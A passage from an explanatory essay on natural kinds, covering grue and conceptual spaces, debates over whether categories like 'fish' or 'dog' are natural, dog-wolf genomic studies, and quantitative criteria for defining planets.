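Placing grue in this space requires another dimension, the time at which someone first examines a thing. If 0 stands for a green hue and 1 for a blue one, and time is in years from t, then a green emerald first examined two years before t is at (0, −2), and a blue emerald first examined two years after t is at (1, 2). Both are grue. The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0), stands for a turquoise thing first examined at t. It is neither green nor blue, so it isn't grue, and the region for grue is not convex. The region for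 green is convex, because it covers the same hues at every time.

Gärdenfors offers a reason why minds would favour convex regions. Suppose a person remembers one typical example of each colour and assigns every new shade to the nearest example. The border between two colours then runs halfway between their examples. Each side of such a border is convex, and any overlap of convex areas is also convex, so every colour has a convex region. The person has to remember only the examples and can work out the regions from them.

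Convexity is necessary but not sufficient for naturalness in this theory. Scholz and Vosgerau note that "non-black" is presumably a convex region of colour space, though few people would call it a natural category. On a single dimension, any unbroken stretch is convex, so "heavier than 5 kg" is convex, and so is "below 0" in world A.

Whether a region is convex also doesn't depend on what is in it, and a region with nothing in it can still be convex. In Yudkowsky's picture of birds, convexity is about the shape of the glow, not the arrangement of the points underneath. Someone who knew the whole space and the score a detector gives at each place in it could check for convexity without learning which things exist. Gärdenfors's criterion is therefore almost the opposite of Lewis's, because it depends only on the detector and its space.

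People who say "grue" could measure things on a scale from grue to bleen. Grue would then form a single region, and green would split in two at time t. Gärdenfors can reply that human perception supplies the dimensions, and that humans don't perceive things on that scale. This is a good explanation of why people find green the easier concept, but it doesn't show that green is the more natural category independently of human perception.

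### Economical concepts and empty regions

In 2019 Igor Douven and Gärdenfors added conditions, which they hoped would together be enough to make a concept natural. They treated a system of concepts as a design problem for a creature with limited memory. A good system has enough concepts to be informative but few enough to learn and remember. A single word for all colours would convey nothing, and a separate word for each of a million shades would be impossible to learn. The typical examples should also represent their categories well and be easy to tell apart, and people should be able to learn each concept from a few cases.

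They also wanted things in the same category to be as similar as possible, and things in different categories to be as dissimilar as possible. The cognitive scientist Terry Regier and his colleagues had turned this idea into a formula in 2007. If sim(x, y) is the similarity of two things on a scale from 0 to 1, a system of categories scores

W = Σ sim(x, y) + Σ [1 − sim(x, y)]

where the first sum runs over pairs in the same category and the second over pairs in different categories.

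Four pebbles are enough to show how it works. Suppose that they weigh 1, 5, 7 and 8 grams, and that the similarity of two pebbles is 1 minus a tenth of the difference in their weights. There are three places to divide them into a lighter and a heavier group:

| Division | Similarity within groups | Dissimilarity between groups | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5, 7, 8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 1, 5 / 7, 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
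| 1, 5, 7 / 8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The best division runs through the widest gap, between 1 and 5 grams. This fits another proposal, that the boundaries of natural categories should run through regions where few things lie, which spread, scatter and convexity don't take into account. By this standard, "below 5" is more natural than "below 0" in world A, because hardly anything lies near 5 and a great many things lie near 0. Once someone has chosen the measurements, naturalness also doesn't depend on the detector, because the gap between 1 and 5 grams is the same whoever sorts the four pebbles and however confidently they do it.

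But the sums in the table include only pebbles that exist, whereas Gärdenfors uses the formula to sum over every object the space could represent, existing or not. If we sum over every possible weight from 0 to 10 grams, using the same measure of similarity, every dividing line gets exactly the same score. The gap no longer affects the result because the calculation doesn't take into account which pebbles exist. A different measure of similarity might give some lines better scores than others, but still not because of which pebbles exist.

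There is good evidence that pressures of this kind shape human concepts. In a 2013 experiment by Xu and colleagues, people saw how someone else had named certain colours, and then they named other colours themselves. Their answers became the examples for the next group, and so on for thirteen generations. The naming systems quickly became similar to those found in the world's languages. Learning and memory alone were enough to produce this, since the range of colours stayed the same throughout.

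### Orcs and wizards

Scholz and Vosgerau accept that such criteria describe human concepts well. They object that philosophers have wanted naturalness to solve two problems, and that Gärdenfors and Douven have solved only one. The first problem is that there are far too many possible categories. One can invent a description for any collection of things, such as "fungi that grow within 100 metres of my house", so a reasoner needs some way to set nearly all of these categories aside. Criteria of mental economy do this, because contrived concepts are hard to process and convey little. The second problem is ensuring that the remaining categories correspond to something in the world.

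Scholz and Vosgerau extend the argument to fictional kinds. Most readers of fantasy novels have a good concept of an orc. It is easy to learn, it has typical examples, and nobody confuses orcs with wizards. Orcs would therefore probably count as a natural kind by Gärdenfors's criteria, even though they don't exist. Nobody has yet plotted orcs in a conceptual space to check, but none of the criteria requires a category to have members, so it is hard to see what would exclude them. Scholz and Vosgerau argue that a theory with this result is no longer about naturalness.

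Gärdenfors's main reply is that concepts develop through contact with the world. Creatures whose concepts led them badly astray would have died out, so the concepts that survive must be adapted to reality. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, Scholz (2025) objects that poor reasoning can also help a creature survive. A rabbit that treats every rustle as a fox is usually wrong but may live longer as a result. Grue makes the difficulty worse. Every green leaf that our ancestors examined was also grue, so creatures that generalised about grue leaves would have eaten the same meals and left as many descendants as creatures that generalised about green ones. Any advantage "green" has in predicting what happens after 2100 can't have affected natural selection so far.

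In 2024, Douven offered a different defence, arguing that natural concepts depend on the mind in one sense but are still objective, because no one controls the principles that determine them. He also borrowed an idea from Lewis, who held that the laws of nature are the axioms of whichever system describes the world with the best combination of simplicity and strength. Natural concepts might be the ones that such a system uses. The concept of an orc would then not be natural, since no good description of the world mentions orcs.

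Scholz and Vosgerau agree that people can't choose their concepts at will, but they don't think this is enough, because a mistake that everyone is bound to make is still a mistake. They also doubt that internal criteria could ever guarantee a connection to the right properties. The appeal to a best system seems more promising than they allow, because whether a system describes the world well depends on the world. But if that is what excludes orcs, then they are excluded by how well the system fits the facts, not by convexity or economy.

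Their own suggestion, *ecological empiricism*, is that natural concepts refer to properties people discover by interacting with the world. Some of the regularities people learn are largely conventional, such as eating spaghetti with a fork and spoon. Others depend mainly on the world, such as being unable to carry a long rod sideways through a narrow door. Scientific measurement is a refined way of finding regularities that depend mainly on the world, because scientists design and calibrate instruments to reduce their own influence on the result. On this view, people need detectors to find out which categories are natural, but the detectors don't make them natural. For example, a thermometer doesn't create the difference between hot and cold, and a badly made one can give wrong readings.

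### One ranking or several?

Each proposal so far has assumed that naturalness is one thing. Lewis used it to explain what makes things similar, what makes a generalisation a law of nature, and which generalisations evidence supports, and also in a theory of what words and thoughts are about. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, suggest listing these uses and asking how many of them any single ranking of properties could serve. Possible answers range from the view of an enthusiast for Lewis's theory, that exactly one ranking serves them all, to that of a thorough sceptic, that no ranking serves even an interesting part of the list, with many positions in between. Dorr and Hawthorne don't choose one.

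Dorr and Hawthorne prefer this to asking directly whether some properties are more natural than others, because people can answer yes or no to that question without disagreeing about anything else. Someone who thinks astrology is worthless can still agree that some people are Geminis. Similarly, a philosopher might think Lewis was wrong about nearly everything naturalness explains and still allow that "charged" is more natural than "charged or part of a spoon". They treat how vague the word "natural" is as a separate question, on which enthusiasts and sceptics may also differ.

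The disagreements over definitions give some reason to doubt that one ranking can serve every purpose. A ranking by length of definition puts electric charge at or near the top and dogs far down. A ranking by how much we can infer about a thing from its category would put "dog" high up. If Gómez Sánchez is right about pain, the two rankings differ in which of two properties comes first, not just in how far apart those properties are. Jonathan Schaffer has defended a view that would reduce the conflict. On his view, the properties that matter come from sciences at every level, so biology is no worse a source of them than physics.

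For a category like "dog", the second ranking is the relevant one, and we can use it without the first. We can ask how much dogs have in common without knowing how to define them in terms of particles. Both rankings are independent of detectors, because what follows from being a dog doesn't depend on how dog-like anyone finds a Chihuahua.

Some philosophers deny that the world itself makes some categories more natural than others. They accept that "green" and "grue" differ in how they relate to people, for instance in how briefly English speakers can express them. But on their view, to call a category natural is to say that it suits human interests.

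### Whales, fish and the purposes of categories

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, presented a version of this view to a wide audience in a 2014 essay, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) later released as a reading. He began with people who argue that the Bible contains errors because it calls the creature that swallowed Jonah a fish, when whales are mammals. Alexander argued that the ancient Hebrews would have made no mistake in calling a whale a fish, even if they had sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea.

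He imagined King Solomon running two government departments, the Ministry of Dag for creatures of the water and the Ministry of Behemah for animals of the land. Whales belong with the first, because anyone who deals with whales needs ships. A comment on the question *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, on the online forum *LessWrong*, gives a real example of a category made for a purpose. Some astronomers of the past counted nine moving bodies in the sky. Seven were the Sun, the Moon and the five planets visible to the naked eye. The other two, Rahu and Ketu, were the points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, which aren't objects. But eclipses happen when the Moon is near one of these points, so people who wanted to predict eclipses had good reason to list them. The commenter adds that the list was a poor basis for discovering how the planets move.

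If categories are evaluated only by how well they serve people's purposes, a category's naturalness depends on people, but not necessarily on how well things fit it. Solomon could judge a whale to be a very poor example of a fish and still send it to the Ministry of Dag.

Zack Davis, another writer on the forum, argues against this view in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He agrees that ancient sailors weren't wrong to group dolphins with salmon. Dolphins and fish both evolved to move through water, so someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But someone who predicts that dolphins lay eggs, because 97% of known fish species do, will be wrong. A second grouping, with monkeys and horses, leads to the correct prediction that dolphins don't lay eggs.

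Davis uses a four-dimensional feature space to explain how both groupings can be real. Suppose that the first two dimensions measure features that water-dwelling animals share, and the last two measure features that mammals share. A typical fish is at (1, 2, 2, 1), a typical land mammal at (8, 9, 9, 10), and a dolphin at (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2). The dolphin is very close to the fish on the first two measurements and to the land mammal on the last two. A person's values may determine which measurements to attend to, but once those are chosen, the animals' positions determine where the clusters are, regardless of anyone's preferences.

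He also gives an example of what happens when someone ignores the clusters. Suppose that things called Foos have three measurements near (1, 2, 3), and an equal number of other things have measurements near (2, 4, 6). Someone redefines "Foo" to cover both groups, then meets a thing whose first measurement is 2. If she relies only on her new category, her best guess for the other two measurements is the average for all Foos, 3 and 4.5, but the right answer is about 4 and 6. She can get it right only by remembering that there are two groups, and then she is still using the old categories.

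Davis measures the loss with an imagined example in which two thirds of all jobs are low in pay, authority and prestige of title, and the other third are high in all three. Learning a job's title then removes all uncertainty about its pay, which is 0.918 bits of information. If employers give half of the low-paid workers an impressive title such as "Vice President" without changing anyone's pay, a title provides only 0.252 bits of information about pay. Employers are free to use words as they please, but this use makes "Vice President" a worse category for anyone who wants to know what a job pays.

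Alexander and Davis are closer than their argument suggests. Alexander's Solomon chooses his categories so that he can send out ships, and they serve him well only because whales live in the sea. Davis accepts that a different purpose may call for a different category, but he denies that someone who has settled on what to predict can still put the boundary wherever she likes. In the discussion of a later essay, *unnatural categories are optimized for deception* (2021), he sums up his position by saying that the best category depends on what one is trying to predict, and that the data determine the rest.

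Davis's position adds a set of measurements to the formula for naturalness, which previously took only a concept and a world, as in naturalness(dog, the animals there are). None of these inputs is a match score, so naturalness is still independent of detectors. But it is no longer absolute in the way Lewis wanted, and someone has to choose the measurements. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis has an opponent object to this by asking why anybody but a professional biologist should care more about a dolphin's ancestors than about its visible shape. One answer is that grouping by ancestry allows more predictions, about milk, lungs, bones and blood as well as eggs. That helps anyone who doesn't yet know what she will need to predict. Solomon did know, so he could reasonably ignore this advantage.

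Which whole numbers count as similar depends on the feature being compared. For someone who needs to know how large a number is, 2 is close to 3 and very far from 12,342, and a division into odd and even is useless. For someone who needs to know whether she can deal a number of cards equally to two players, 2 and 12,342 are alike and 3 is different. Davis concedes in the same discussion that the grouping in such cases depends entirely on the choice of feature. Another participant replies that there is no ready-made list of features to choose from, and that finding the right ones is most of the problem. He suggests looking for a summary of a group, such as what trees have in common, that leaves nothing further to learn about one member by studying the others. If the world contains only a few such summaries, then it would also determine what to measure, leaving people much less to choose.

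## Is "dog" a natural kind?

Nearly every theory counts chemical elements as natural kinds, so they don't help much in choosing between theories. Dogs are a harder case because they descend from wolves, still interbreed with them, and vary more in size than any other land mammal. "Dog" is far down Lewis's ranking by length of definition, so anyone who thinks it is a natural kind needs another reason.

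### A hidden essence

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can name a kind before they know what makes something a member of it. People called certain samples of liquid "water", and the word applied to whatever was the same stuff as those samples. Chemists later discovered that this stuff is H₂O. On this view, a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else would not be water, however well it matched people's idea of water.

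Being H₂O is the *essence* of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a kind's essence as a property, or set of properties, that every member of the kind has and nothing else has. In the best cases, the essence also explains the kind's other properties, as the structure of the water molecule explains why ice floats.

Kripke applied the idea to animals too. He imagined that we found creatures that looked just like tigers but turned out to be reptiles. He thought we would conclude that they weren't tigers, rather than that some tigers are reptiles.

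Most philosophers of biology now think animal species have no essence. Even if geneticists found a variant that every living dog had and no other animal did, a puppy born tomorrow could lack it because of a mutation and still be a dog. A dog could also mate with a wolf, and their distant descendants could be wolves that carried the variant. *Ancient dog introgression into the Iberian wolf genome* (2025) identifies a similar case, a stretch of DNA in wolves from Spain and Portugal that apparently came from dogs. Obvious traits can't be the essence of dogs either. Basenjis, an African breed, rarely bark, some breeds have almost no hair, and wolves have the same number of teeth as most dogs.

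Some variants come close. *Whole-Genome Data to Investigate Recent and Historical Dog Introgression Patterns in Italian Wolves* (2025) reports 6,927 variants on which dogs and Italian wolves differ almost completely, all in genes that earlier research had linked to behaviour. But it compared dogs with only one regional population of wolves and left out animals of mixed ancestry. The variants are excellent evidence of which group an animal belongs to, but an animal could lack any one of them and still belong to its group.

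Some essentialists therefore argue that the essence of a dog is its descent from a particular ancestral population. This definition includes dogs that have no hair or don't bark, and excludes other animals that look like dogs. However, ancestry doesn't explain a dog's traits the way molecular structure explains the behaviour of water, since a lineage can change greatly over time. It also doesn't settle how much of an animal's ancestry has to come from dogs for it to count as one.

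### Traits that stay together

In the late 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*. "Homeostatic" comes from biology, where it describes processes that keep something stable, such as body temperature. Such a kind has properties that tend to occur together, and causes that keep them together. No single property is required for membership.

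Dogs tend to share a cluster of traits, which includes barking, tolerating people, coming into season more than once a year and digesting starch well. Each trait has exceptions. For example, basenjis usually come into season only once a year. Dingoes typically have two copies of a gene for digesting starch, as most wolves do, while most other dogs have many more.

One reason dogs share many traits is that they inherited them from the same ancestors. *Ancient East Asian dog lineage is revealed by genome of ancient Korean dogs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes dogs as a single branch of the family tree, which grew out of a branch of East Asian wolves.

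Interbreeding is another cause, since it mixes dogs' genes and prevents populations from diverging. Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, put the number of dogs in the world at nearly a billion, more than 80% of which live and breed freely. Of the mixed-breed pets whose ancestry they analysed, 66% had substantial ancestry from four or more breeds.

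Development contributes too. A puppy's skull, jaw and muscles grow in response to one another, so they usually work together even in a breed with an odd face. People have also fed and bred the dogs they could live with, and driven off or killed many of the others.

These causes justify inferences from some dogs to others. A vet who learns that a drug harms several dogs has reason to be careful with the next one, because the same ancestry and development probably gave it a similar liver. No comparable causes keep the properties of round green things together. Boyd's theory also allows degrees of naturalness, which depend on how many properties cluster and how reliably their causes hold them together. The theory doesn't require anyone to rate how dog-like an animal is.

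### How cleanly do dogs separate from wolves?

Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, needed a way to tell ancient dogs from ancient wolves. They relied on *genetic drift*, the random change in how common each variant is that builds up in a lineage over generations. Animals from the same lineage share some of these changes. For each variant, let x be its frequency in the unidentified animal, b its frequency in a modern Basenji and w its frequency in a wolf from Xinjiang. The measure is, roughly, the average over all variants of

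(w − x)(w − b)

If the wolf lacks a variant and the other animal and the Basenji each have two copies, the product is (0 − 1)(0 − 1) = 1. If only the Basenji has it, the product is (0 − 0)(0 − 1) = 0. A high average therefore means the animal and the Basenji differ from the wolf in the same ways.

The test clearly separated known dogs from known wolves. Bergström and colleagues designed it to use 486,547 variants, but data on about 500 were enough, and the team identified 141 of 216 ancient remains. Which variants researchers can read depends largely on what has survived in the bone, so these 500 are not a special set that defines dogs. The test combines the small amount of information that each variant carries.

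This test is a detector that gives each animal a match score. The evidence that "dog" is a natural kind is that the scores of known dogs and wolves fall into separate groups, and that the members of each group share a history that explains the separation. One animal's score would not be evidence of this.

The separation is not complete, because dogs and wolves have mated many times. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (2026) reports signs of mixing in the Near East as early as 15,800 years ago. In 2025 Audrey Lin and colleagues published an analysis of about 2,700 dog and wolf genomes. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *From Shiloh Shepherds to Chihuahuas*, they found that almost two-thirds of breed dogs, and every village dog they examined, had some wolf ancestry from after domestication. Live Science's *Most modern dogs have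 wolf DNA from relatively recent interbreeding* dates the crosses that gave breed dogs this ancestry to about 2,600 years ago on average.

Smithsonian magazine's *A DNA Analysis of Almost 3,000 Canines* reports that, among dogs with any wolf DNA, it makes up an average of just 0.14% of the genome. Some outside experts doubt that researchers can reliably detect so little. Genes have also moved from dogs to wolves, and half of the wolf genomes contained some dog DNA.

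Wolfdogs are the clearest intermediates. Breeders created the Czechoslovakian and Saarloos wolfdogs in the twentieth century by crossing dogs with wolves, and 23% to 40% of their genomes comes from wolves. The next highest figure that the museum gives for a breed is 5.7%, for a French hound. The gap between 5.7% and 23% exists because few people want to breed dogs in that range, though anyone could do so within a few years by mating wolfdogs with Labradors.

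### Where dingoes fall

Dingoes have lived in Australia for at least 3,500 years, for most of that time without contact with other dogs. Kim and colleagues place them inside the dog branch, close to the ancient dogs of Korea, so they are dogs by descent. But *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* (2020) plotted 109 animals by genetic similarity and found three groups: wolves, dogs, and dingoes together with the closely related New Guinea singing dogs.

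Several studies concluded that dingoes now interbreed widely with domestic dogs, especially in south-eastern Australia. *Genetic structure and common ancestry expose the dingo-dog hybrid myth* (Weeks, Kriesner and colleagues, 2024) disputes this, arguing that the software behind those studies can't determine whether dogs and dingoes both inherited a shared genetic variant from a common ancestor or dingoes acquired it by mating with dogs.

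One of their own tests can. Take variants that wolves lack. Let m be the number that domestic dogs share with dingoes but not with singing dogs, and n the number that they share with singing dogs but not with dingoes. Then

D = (m − n) / (m + n)

If neither group has mated with domestic dogs since they separated, m and n should be about equal and D close to zero. If dingoes have mated with dogs, m should be larger. With 330 variants of the first sort and 270 of the second, for example, D would be 0.1. Weeks and colleagues used this and other methods on samples that included 380 free-ranging animals, and found no evidence that genes from domestic dogs had entered the wild dingo population. The samples also included known crosses born in captivity, so dingoes and dogs can interbreed.

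Boyd's causes therefore support different classifications of dingoes. Dingoes share descent with dogs but, at least in the wild, seem not to interbreed with them much. Weeks and colleagues think dingoes are becoming a new species. If so, "dog" is about as natural with dingoes as without them, and the choice depends on whether one cares more about their past or their future.

### Breeds are easy to identify but predict little behaviour

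Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and analysed the DNA of 2,155. For 98.7% of registered purebreds, the breed their genetic method ranked first matched the one the owner had named. Kislik, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Inference of admixture in dogs from whole genome sequences*, have since developed another method, using reference genomes from 65 breeds.

Such accuracy is possible because breeds, like dogs as a whole, differ in how common a great many variants are. Few variants separate one breed completely from the others. Morrill and colleagues searched 16.7 million variants in the 13 breeds for which they had the most genomes, and found only 332 that every sequenced member of one breed had and no other breed did. Nearly all of these were in places with no obvious function.

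People do much worse than the genetic test at identifying a mixed-breed dog's ancestry. More than 26,000 volunteers looked at such dogs and guessed up to three breeds for each, and on average they identified about 21% of a dog's ancestry.

A dog's breed is also a weak predictor of its behaviour. Breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour among purebred dogs. The other 91% is variation within breeds, so knowing a dog's breed reduces the typical error in guessing its behaviour by only about 5% (√0.91 ≈ 0.95). A golden retriever had a 40% chance of being rated by its owner in the top quarter for friendliness towards people, compared with 22% for a mixed-breed dog. That difference is useful, but most golden retrievers still fall outside the top quarter. Breed had about five times as large an effect on physical traits.

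*Genetic testing predicts appearance but not behavior in dogs* (Lord, Sohrab and colleagues, 2025) supports the contrast. The researchers used data on more than 3,000 dogs to check genetic variants that companies use to predict personality. None predicted behaviour, though the researchers found strong genetic associations with height, leg length and ear shape. They suggest that the earlier studies went wrong by using average behaviour for each breed, which can make any variant that is common in a breed look like a cause of that breed's temperament.

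Breed does have some effect on behavior. Morrill and colleagues found that border collie ancestry made even mixed-breed dogs somewhat more responsive to commands. *Natural Born Detourers* (2025) objects to treating breeds as merely different "outfits" on the same animal, and reports that ancestry is related to how well some working breeds learn by watching others. Breeds seem to be real but narrow clusters, which breeders maintain by controlling which dogs mate. Knowing that an animal is a dog helps predict its diet, diseases and offspring, while also knowing that it is a beagle mostly helps predict what it looks like.

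### The thylacine and the Chihuahua

The extinct thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, had a head, jaws and body so like a dog's that its scientific name means roughly "dog-headed pouched animal". But it was a marsupial, whose newborn young grew in a pouch, and it was more closely related to kangaroos than to any dog. Its ancestors split from those of dogs well over 100 million years ago. The two animals came to look alike because they had similar ways of life, a process biologists call *convergent evolution*.

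Someone judging only by outline might well rate a thylacine as more dog-like than a Chihuahua. If she then treated it as a dog, she would be right that it ate meat but wrong about how it reproduced. In Boyd's terms, the thylacine had some of the properties in the dog cluster, but they had different causes, so what people know about dogs applies to thylacines only where those causes happened to have the same effect.

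The Chihuahua is the reverse case, an unusual dog that is still fully a dog. *You talkin' to me?* reports that adult Great Danes weigh about thirty times as much as adult Chihuahuas. Lin and colleagues traced about 0.2% of the Chihuahua's genome to wolves, and Cockerill (2026), in *It Turns Out Chihuahuas Are Actually Part Coyote*, reports that the breed shares some genes with coyotes. Even so, the Chihuahua belongs to the dog lineage, produces fertile puppies with other dogs, and gets the same diseases.

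Experts can make this sort of mistake too. Archaeologists had suggested that remains from Goyet cave in Belgium, about 13,700 years old, belonged to an early dog, because the animal was small and the remains had red stains and signs of human handling. Bergström and colleagues found that its ancestry was entirely wolf, but they add that it might still have been tame.

A DNA test would have shown that the thylacine wasn't a dog. So these cases show that some detectors, though not necessarily all, respond to something other than what holds the kind together. Knowing that the DNA test is the better detector requires knowing enough about the animals' history to tell which similarities come from shared ancestry and which from convergence.

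### Can several classifications be equally real?

John Dupré denies that natural kinds need gaps between them, and that there is one correct way to sort living things. He calls his view *promiscuous realism*. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, while gardeners and cooks did not count them as lilies. Dupré thinks both groupings can reflect real similarities, and that a botanist's purposes don't take priority over a cook's.

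*An isolated population reveals greater genetic structuring of the Australian dingo* notes that much of Australia's legislation puts dingoes, stray domestic dogs and crosses between them into one category, "wild dogs". This makes sense to a sheep farmer, since any of these animals may attack sheep. Conservationists need a different category, because they want to protect dingoes in particular.

Critics usually object that if every useful grouping is real, calling a category natural tells us almost nothing. Dupré can reply that the members of a grouping must still share real similarities that matter to some inquiry, and "round and green things" do not.

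As Davis argued about dolphins, the purpose of a classification can't determine the facts on which the classification depends. In parts of south-eastern Australia, the law protects "pure" dingoes but allows people to kill hybrids. If Weeks and colleagues are right, many of the animals killed as hybrids were simply dingoes.

### Objections to property clusters

The philosophers of science Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon argue that Boyd's theory leaves out kinds that scientists recognise and lets in kinds that they reject. Ereshefsky has pointed out that taxonomists go by ancestry when it conflicts with similarity, whereas Boyd's clusters seem to be based on similarity. A caterpillar resembles caterpillars of other species more than it resembles the butterfly it will become, but biologists classify it with the butterfly. The theory may also let in dog-shaped predators as a kind, because thylacines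 and wolves share a cluster of traits with a common explanation, but no taxonomist puts them in one group.

Ereshefsky and Reydon propose looking instead at *classificatory programmes*, which are ways scientists sort things for a stated aim. They count a category as a natural kind if it belongs to a programme that is coherent, testable, and successful.

Defenders of clusters reply that a cluster can include relations, such as having certain ancestors or being able to mate with certain animals, and conditional traits, such as producing milk if female and nursing. Caterpillars then belong in the same cluster as the butterflies they become. They answer the other example by saying that ecologists do have a use for a group of dog-shaped predators, even though it isn't a species. Brigandt (2009), in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, defends clusters against such objections. He also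 argues that we can treat a species as a kind or as a single historical object with animals as its parts, depending on what we want to explain.

The reply works, but the theory loses some of its content. If ancestry can be in the cluster, someone has to decide how much it counts. Suppose people had domesticated a separate population of wolves and bred animals just like dogs. Whether those animals were dogs would depend on that decision. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ancient animals they classify as wolves might have been domesticated independently, and say they use "dog" only for members of the known lineage. Boyd's theory permits that choice but doesn't require it.

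A different objection is that no sharp boundary separates dogs from wolves. Wolfdogs are a mix of the two, and dogs evolved from wolves over many generations, without any wolf giving birth to a puppy of another kind. Locke would have concluded that people drew the line between dogs and wolves.

Boyd answers that we should expect unclear cases in kinds held together by imperfect causes. A rule could remove them, for example by counting an animal as a dog only if less than 25% of its ancestry comes from recent wolves, but that cutoff would be as arbitrary as a body weight of 5 kg. Boyd's answer is convincing as long as intermediates are uncommon, which statistical tests can check. The continuous series of ancestors linking dogs to wolves is less of a problem than it seems, because those animals are dead and a vet makes inferences about living dogs.

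### The answers for "dog", "wolf" and "pet"

| Theory | Dog | Wolf | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence inside the animal | No | No | No |
| Essence in ancestry | Yes | Only if dogs count as wolves | No |
| Property clusters | Yes, with unclear cases | Yes, with unclear cases | Barely |
| Dupré's pluralism | Yes | Yes | For some purposes |
| Classificatory programmes | Yes, in the study of domestication | Yes, in ecology | Only if a successful programme uses it |

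By ancestry, wolves are a less natural group than dogs, because dogs descend from wolves. *Japanese wolves are most closely related to dogs* (2024) reports that the extinct wolves of Japan were more closely related to dogs than other wolves are. A group containing a common ancestor of all wolves and all its descendants would therefore include dogs. On Boyd's theory, wolves can still be a kind without dogs, because they mostly mate with one another and live by hunting, which keeps their traits together.

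"Pet" covers goldfish, parrots, tarantulas and most dogs in Europe. Being a pet, like being married, depends on human arrangements, but it supports far fewer predictions. If we know that an animal is a pet, we can guess that somebody feeds it and that it is probably not very dangerous, but we can't tell whether it has legs. That may be enough for a landlord deciding what to allow in a flat.

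## How can one test whether the world has a gap where a category draws its line?

Researchers could first try the genetic test that separates dogs from wolves on animals whose identity nobody disputed. But astronomers and psychologists have had to test categories without an agreed list of members. Astronomers argued over whether Pluto is a planet, and psychologists still argue over whether people with a given mental disorder form a distinct group or are at the high end of a scale. Both fields have made progress by studying how a whole population is distributed.

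### Which bodies can clear their orbits?

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), which decides on names and definitions in astronomy, defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto stopped counting as a planet because it shares its region with a belt of smaller icy bodies. But the IAU didn't say how clear a neighbourhood has to be, and no planet's neighbourhood is perfectly clear, because asteroids and comets keep entering it.

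Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, replaced the phrase with a calculation. Whenever a small body passes a larger one, the larger one's gravity changes its orbit slightly. These nudges add up at random until the small body has left the region. Margot calculated the smallest mass that could empty a zone of a standard width in ten billion years, which is roughly the Sun's lifetime as an ordinary star. A body's *discriminant*, written Π, compares its own mass with that one:

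Π = mass of the body / mass needed to clear its orbit

For bodies orbiting the Sun, this works out as

Π = 807 × m / a^(9/8)

where m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. A distant body scores lower because it takes longer to complete each orbit, and so has fewer encounters in the time available.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Π |
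|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 317.9 | 40,000 |
| Earth | 1 | 810 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 130 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 54 |
| Ceres (the largest asteroid) | 0.00016 | 0.040 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.028 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 0.020 |

Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, about 1,350 times that of Ceres, and no known body orbiting the Sun falls between them. Margot put the dividing line at Π = 1, but any line between 0.04 and 54 would pick out the same eight planets. His choice of ten billion years also makes little difference. With a tenth of that time, the mass needed to clear an orbit would be about six times as large, and Mars would still score about 9.

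Soter's *What is a Planet?* (2006) had already reported gaps of four to five orders of magnitude using other measures of how far a body dominates its orbit. The width of such a gap means little in itself, because some of the earlier measures rise with the square of a body's mass, which stretches every difference, as the steeper detector did in the two imaginary worlds. But squaring the masses can't move a body into or out of the gap.

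Soter also gives a reason why few bodies should fall in between. Planets grow in a disk of material around a young star. Over time the disk tends to produce a few large bodies whose orbits keep them from colliding, while the leftovers stay small. If that is right, "planet" follows a division that would exist without astronomers, and the cause of that division should operate around other stars too.

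### Roundness has no such gap

The IAU's requirement that a planet be nearly round is much harder to apply. In *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) compared the shapes of 62 bodies in the Solar System and found that the change from irregular to round is gradual. The bodies of intermediate or uncertain shape vary in mass by a factor of about 100. Whether one of them is round depends on its density, material strength, and history of heating and collisions.

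Shape is also difficult to observe. Some twenty years after discovering Orcus and Salacia, two bodies beyond Neptune that are each roughly 900 km across, astronomers are still unsure of their shapes. Better telescopes would solve this problem, but shapes would still vary continuously, with no gap at the category's boundary.

Without a gap, people who need a cutoff have to choose one, and their choices differ. Margot and colleagues suggest a mass of 10²¹ kg as a rough guide to roundness, while *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) puts the minimum at half that. Tethys, a moon of Saturn, has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁰ kg, which is above the second figure but below the first. The choice doesn't affect the list of planets, because every body around the Sun that is heavy enough to clear its orbit is far heavier than either figure.

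### Letting an algorithm look for groups

Margot and colleagues used *unsupervised clustering* to address the suspicion that astronomers designed Π to produce the eight planets they already had in mind. In this approach, an algorithm groups things by their measurements without using any existing classification. Their main method, k-means, divides the bodies into a chosen number of groups in the way that minimizes the sum of the squared distances from each body to its group's average.

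To choose the number of groups, they used a *silhouette score*. For each body, let d be its average distance from the others in its own group and e its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The score is

(e − d) / (the larger of d and e)

A body whose average distance is 1 from the members of its own group and 5 from those of the nearest other group gets a silhouette score of 0.8. The score is negative if the body is closer on average to the other group.

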